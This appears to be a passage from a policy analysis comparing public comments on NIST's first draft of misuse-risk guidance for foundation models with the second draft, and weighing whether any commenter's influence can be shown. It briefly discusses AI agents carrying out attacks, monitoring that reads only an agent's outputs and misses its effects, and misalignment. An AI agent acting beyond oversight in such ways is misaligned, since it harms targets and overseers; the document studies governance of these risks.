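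If the criminal group reaches the model through a cloud company's service, the company can see the group's requests and close its account. The developer knows more about what the model can do, and the maker of the file-transfer program can fix the flaw.

Under the first draft, a cloud company leading the deployment would clearly share responsibility with the developer. Under the second, it might count as a compute provider, a deployer or a distribution platform, depending on the arrangement, and each role has different suggested steps. Microsoft, which trains, hosts and deploys models, would fit several of these roles. Under both drafts, the developer should ask its distribution channels to watch for misuse and share what they find.

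The maker of the vulnerable program is not one of the eight groups, although its update may stop the attack. The institute separately suggested, in its appendix of mitigations, that developers work with cybersecurity professionals to fix vulnerabilities and give those professionals access to a model before releasing it widely. In the example, this would let defenders fix more flaws before the criminals can use them.

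Closing an account does not stop criminals who have downloaded the weights. The second draft suggests somewhat more steps for developers of such models than the first did. They could release the model through a hosted service before publishing the weights, keep a channel open for reports of misuse, and work with hosting platforms against versions that people have modified for harmful purposes. These steps give the developer a continuing role after release, which Microsoft's March 2024 account of responsibility for published weights largely lacked.

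The institute also changed its advice on who should be able to hold a developer to account. In the first draft, Practice 7.2 called for regular disclosure to people who were independent of the development process and empowered to act, for instance by making failings public. In the second draft, it calls for sharing information with other developers, deployers and the rest of the supply chain "to advance the science of AI safety". More organisations might learn how a developer manages risk, but the practice no longer requires any of them to be independent or free to publish the developer's failings.

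## What did other commenters ask for, and can the changes be traced to them?

Trade associations, research centres and safety organisations also commented on the first draft, and many published their letters. They also discussed mapping, measurement and responsibility, so their letters show which of the January 2025 changes organisations other than Microsoft had called for.

BSA (2024), a software trade association, lists Microsoft among its 43 members in a footnote. Three other industry bodies don't list members in their letters: the Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported non-profit that works on safety practices; the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024); and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). Even BSA's letter doesn't prove what Microsoft thought, because an association has to find positions that its members can accept, and BSA's also included OpenAI,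 IBM and Oracle.

### Identifying misuse

Commenters most often asked for an explicit marginal-risk standard. The Frontier Model Forum noted that the institute had already told developers, in the first draft, to compare a model with an attacker's alternatives, and asked whether this meant marginal risk. It pointed out that a search engine can also retrieve dangerous information, so evaluators need to know how much more a model provides. SIIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open models, wanted the same standard. All four cited a July 2024 report on open-weight models by the NTIA, the agency Microsoft had written to that March.

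Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2024) supported the use of marginal risk for a further reason. An attacker can improve an existing model by giving it specialised tools or more computing time, and the gain may match that of a new generation of models. Withholding the new model would then achieve little. In such cases, the researchers suggested helping defenders instead, for example by giving the maintainers of critical software early access. This is a good approach for software flaws, which maintainers can fix, but it is harder to see an equivalent for biological weapons.

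The same researchers thought the draft paid too little attention to AI agents. An agent that finds a flaw, adapts to defences and carries out a whole attack poses a different risk from a model that writes about hacking. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Omaar, 2024) raised the related danger of misuse spreading through networks of agents.

In *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but not as its official view, Schuett, Williams and three colleagues were more concerned with monitoring. They warned that a developer who reads only an agent's outputs may miss the agent's effects on its surroundings. They suggested tracking those effects and having agents identify themselves to the services they use. The second draft discusses agents in its cyber appendix but doesn't mention them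 in its practice on monitoring.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley non-profit, accepted that the guidance was limited to misuse. It looked forward to separate guidance on accidents and misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers didn't intend), and noted that careless attackers could make both more likely. Accidents remain outside the second draft's scope, though its chemical and biological appendix suggests that organisations may consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise.

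The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed arranging the first draft's objectives by a model's lifecycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The second draft keeps the seven objectives but includes a diagram that links them to lifecycle stages. BSA feared that open-ended access for outside experts would expose models to theft and leak trade secrets, and asked that the guidance recognise internal testing. The second draft still suggests that developers consider giving experts such access.

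### Testing and thresholds

Industry and safety groups agreed that the science of testing was immature, but drew opposite conclusions. SIIA wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" when no technical guidance existed for carrying them out, noting that lawmakers, including Colorado's, had begun writing NIST guidance into law. This is a serious argument, because developers could no longer ignore impractical advice once it became law. The AI Alliance similarly asked NIST to recommend research instead of assuming that developers could use safety protocols that did not yet exist.

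MIRI also wanted the institute to say plainly which practices weren't yet reliable, but it thought this uncertainty called for more caution. If a developer can't tell what a powerful model can do, releasing it widely may be inappropriate. A model that fails to exploit one type of security flaw may still exploit another, especially if the attacker gives it the relevant documentation.

The second draft's warnings about immature methods partly satisfy both sides. But the institute did not label individual practices, and it removed "aspirational" from its definition of an objective, which now reads "a target outcome".

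Commenters disagreed more sharply about thresholds. MIRI objected to developers setting their own without outside scrutiny, preferring that qualified third parties set or approve them. It wanted numerical limits, such as a chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 that deploying a model would kill over 1,000 people. It conceded that nobody had a good way to check such a limit, so for the most severe risks it wanted an independently assessed safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

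Schuett and colleagues thought risk estimates were too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They proposed using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. For example, a developer might measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task and require particular safeguards if that help exceeded a preset level. They also recommended safety cases and company-wide safety frameworks for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

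The second draft's Practice 2.1 resembles half of this proposal. The institute dropped its risk thresholds and told developers to match safeguards to capabilities, but it didn't replace those thresholds with capability thresholds.

BSA argued that in-house red teams could be reliable, that red-teaming was expensive for small companies, and that different methods made results hard to compare. It accepted that outside specialists were useful for subjects such as biological weapons. The second draft's looser wording on independence is close to what BSA wanted.

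### Dividing responsibility

SIIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the AI Alliance all asked for guidance covering the whole supply chain. The AI Alliance explained that summarising a restaurant's lunch options carries a different risk from summarising threats from a terrorist organisation, although the technical task is the same. The model's developer can't foresee every use, but the company building an application at least knows what the application is for.

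BSA applied this argument to monitoring by comparing four ways of distributing a model:

- **Through the developer's own interface (API):** the developer sees some activity, but perhaps not its purpose.
- **Inside another company's online software:** the developer typically doesn't know who that company's customers are.
- **On a customer's own computers:** the developer sees nothing after delivery.
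- **As open source:** the developer doesn't even know who is using it.

BSA added that asking distributors to monitor use wouldn't always help, because their contracts may bar them from looking at customers' data. It concluded that deployers were often better placed to notice misuse.

BSA was right that there are limits to what developers can see, but developers must keep some responsibility because a deployer may be the attacker or may prefer not to report a paying customer. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to consider restricting how other companies could modify a model and to set up two-way channels for reporting incidents. MIRI recommended that developers release powerful models in ways they could reverse and have a plan for shutting down access quickly.

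The institute added a supply-chain section but kept the advice on distributors that BSA had criticised. It made a clearer concession on model theft. The AI Alliance had argued that protecting a model's weights made little sense if the developer intended to publish them, and the second draft's third objective includes the words "if necessary".

### Publication and sensitive information

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported documenting safety practices but wanted NIST to clarify that the documents need not be public, since they could reveal how a company manages misuse. To protect trade secrets, BSA said companies shouldn't have to give the underlying documents to third parties. As a compromise on evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum suggested publishing some test questions and keeping the others secret, so that outsiders could check the method without learning everything on the test.

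MIRI wanted documentation to be public by default. Developers would first check whether publication was dangerous and, if it was, share the material only with groups such as regulators, auditors and safety experts. The Chamber's approach, by contrast, would let developers withhold documents without a reason.

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lets developers limit what they share when details are sensitive, for instance by giving those details only to national security authorities. In a footnote, it also advises weighing the danger of exposing sensitive threat profiles against the benefits of transparency. This largely meets the Chamber's concern about security, although the transparency reports remain public. It does less for BSA, because the examples cover security but not trade secrets. The institute doesn't define "sensitive", so a company could use the allowance to withhold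 an embarrassing result.

The institute also narrowed its advice on reporting. The first draft's Practice 7.3 covered "incidents and hazards", and BSA objected that hazards included threats that had caused no harm. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to report near misses because others could learn from them. In the second draft, the practice covers only incidents of misuse.

### Requests and outcomes

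"Adopted" in this table means only that the second draft contains what the commenters requested.

| Request | Asked by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Use marginal risk explicitly | Frontier Model Forum, SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, AI Alliance, Princeton CITP | Adopted |
| Cover the whole supply chain | SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, AI Alliance | Adopted, mostly as suggestions |
| Limit theft protection to models that need it | AI Alliance | Adopted |
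| Recognise in-house red teams | BSA | Partly: independence is one factor among several |
| Label unproven practices aspirational | SIIA | Partly: general warnings only |
| Follow the model's lifecycle | IAPS | Partly: a diagram, but no new structure |
| Address offensive agents separately | Princeton CITP | Partly: in the cyber appendix |
| Use capability thresholds | Schuett and colleagues | Partly: safeguards matched to capabilities, but no preset levels |
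| Clarify that documentation need not be public | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, BSA | Partly: an allowance for sensitive details |
| Have outsiders review risk thresholds | MIRI | Not adopted |
| Require safety cases for the highest-risk or most capable models | MIRI, Schuett and colleagues | Not adopted |

### Reactions to the second draft

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties group, called the revision "a marked improvement" on the first draft. The Center for AI Policy praised the new supply-chain guidance in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

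EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biologists, supported the draft but asked the institute to describe the risks of specialised chemical and biological design tools more fully. It also asked the institute to develop safeguards that would not hold back innovation. Schuett and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that parts of the guidance might suit biological design tools. The institute left specialised models outside the guidance, but acknowledged in a footnote that those for chemistry and biology need additional consideration.

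### Who can claim credit?

NIST's Federal Register notice for the second comment period describes changes "based on the previous round of public comment". NIST's announcement credits its 70-plus experts collectively. Neither document links any change to a particular commenter.

The AI Alliance wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". The changes do overlap with its recommendations, but at least four other groups had also asked NIST to address marginal risk, and two had asked for supply-chain guidance. The Center for AI Policy more cautiously welcomed changes "aligned with our earlier feedback". It cited the greater detail on timelines across the AI lifecycle, but IAPS had requested something similar.

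When several groups want the same thing, any one letter may make little difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that each letter has an independent 40% chance of persuading the institute to make a change. The chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

A sixth letter would raise it to about 95%. If the institute then made the change, the sixth commenter would get what it asked for, even though its letter had added only three percentage points.

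The letters were not independent, because several relied on the same NTIA report. The institute may have responded to the number of requests more than to any one argument. It might also have adopted marginal risk without any letters, since the NTIA already used the term.

A match between a request and a change is better evidence of influence when only one commenter made the request. Among these letters, the best example is probably the phrase "if necessary" in the theft objective, which closely fits the AI Alliance's argument. But another of the 70-plus experts may have raised the same point, or the institute may have thought of it independently.

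The same problem would affect any claim about Microsoft's influence. At least five other commenters asked for marginal risk, and BSA defended in-house red teams, so even if Microsoft's letter did the same, that would not show it caused a change. Microsoft could also have influenced the institute through BSA, but so could the association's 42 other members. Showing that Microsoft caused a change would require both its letter and evidence of how the institute used it, such as an internal record of why staff revised a passage.
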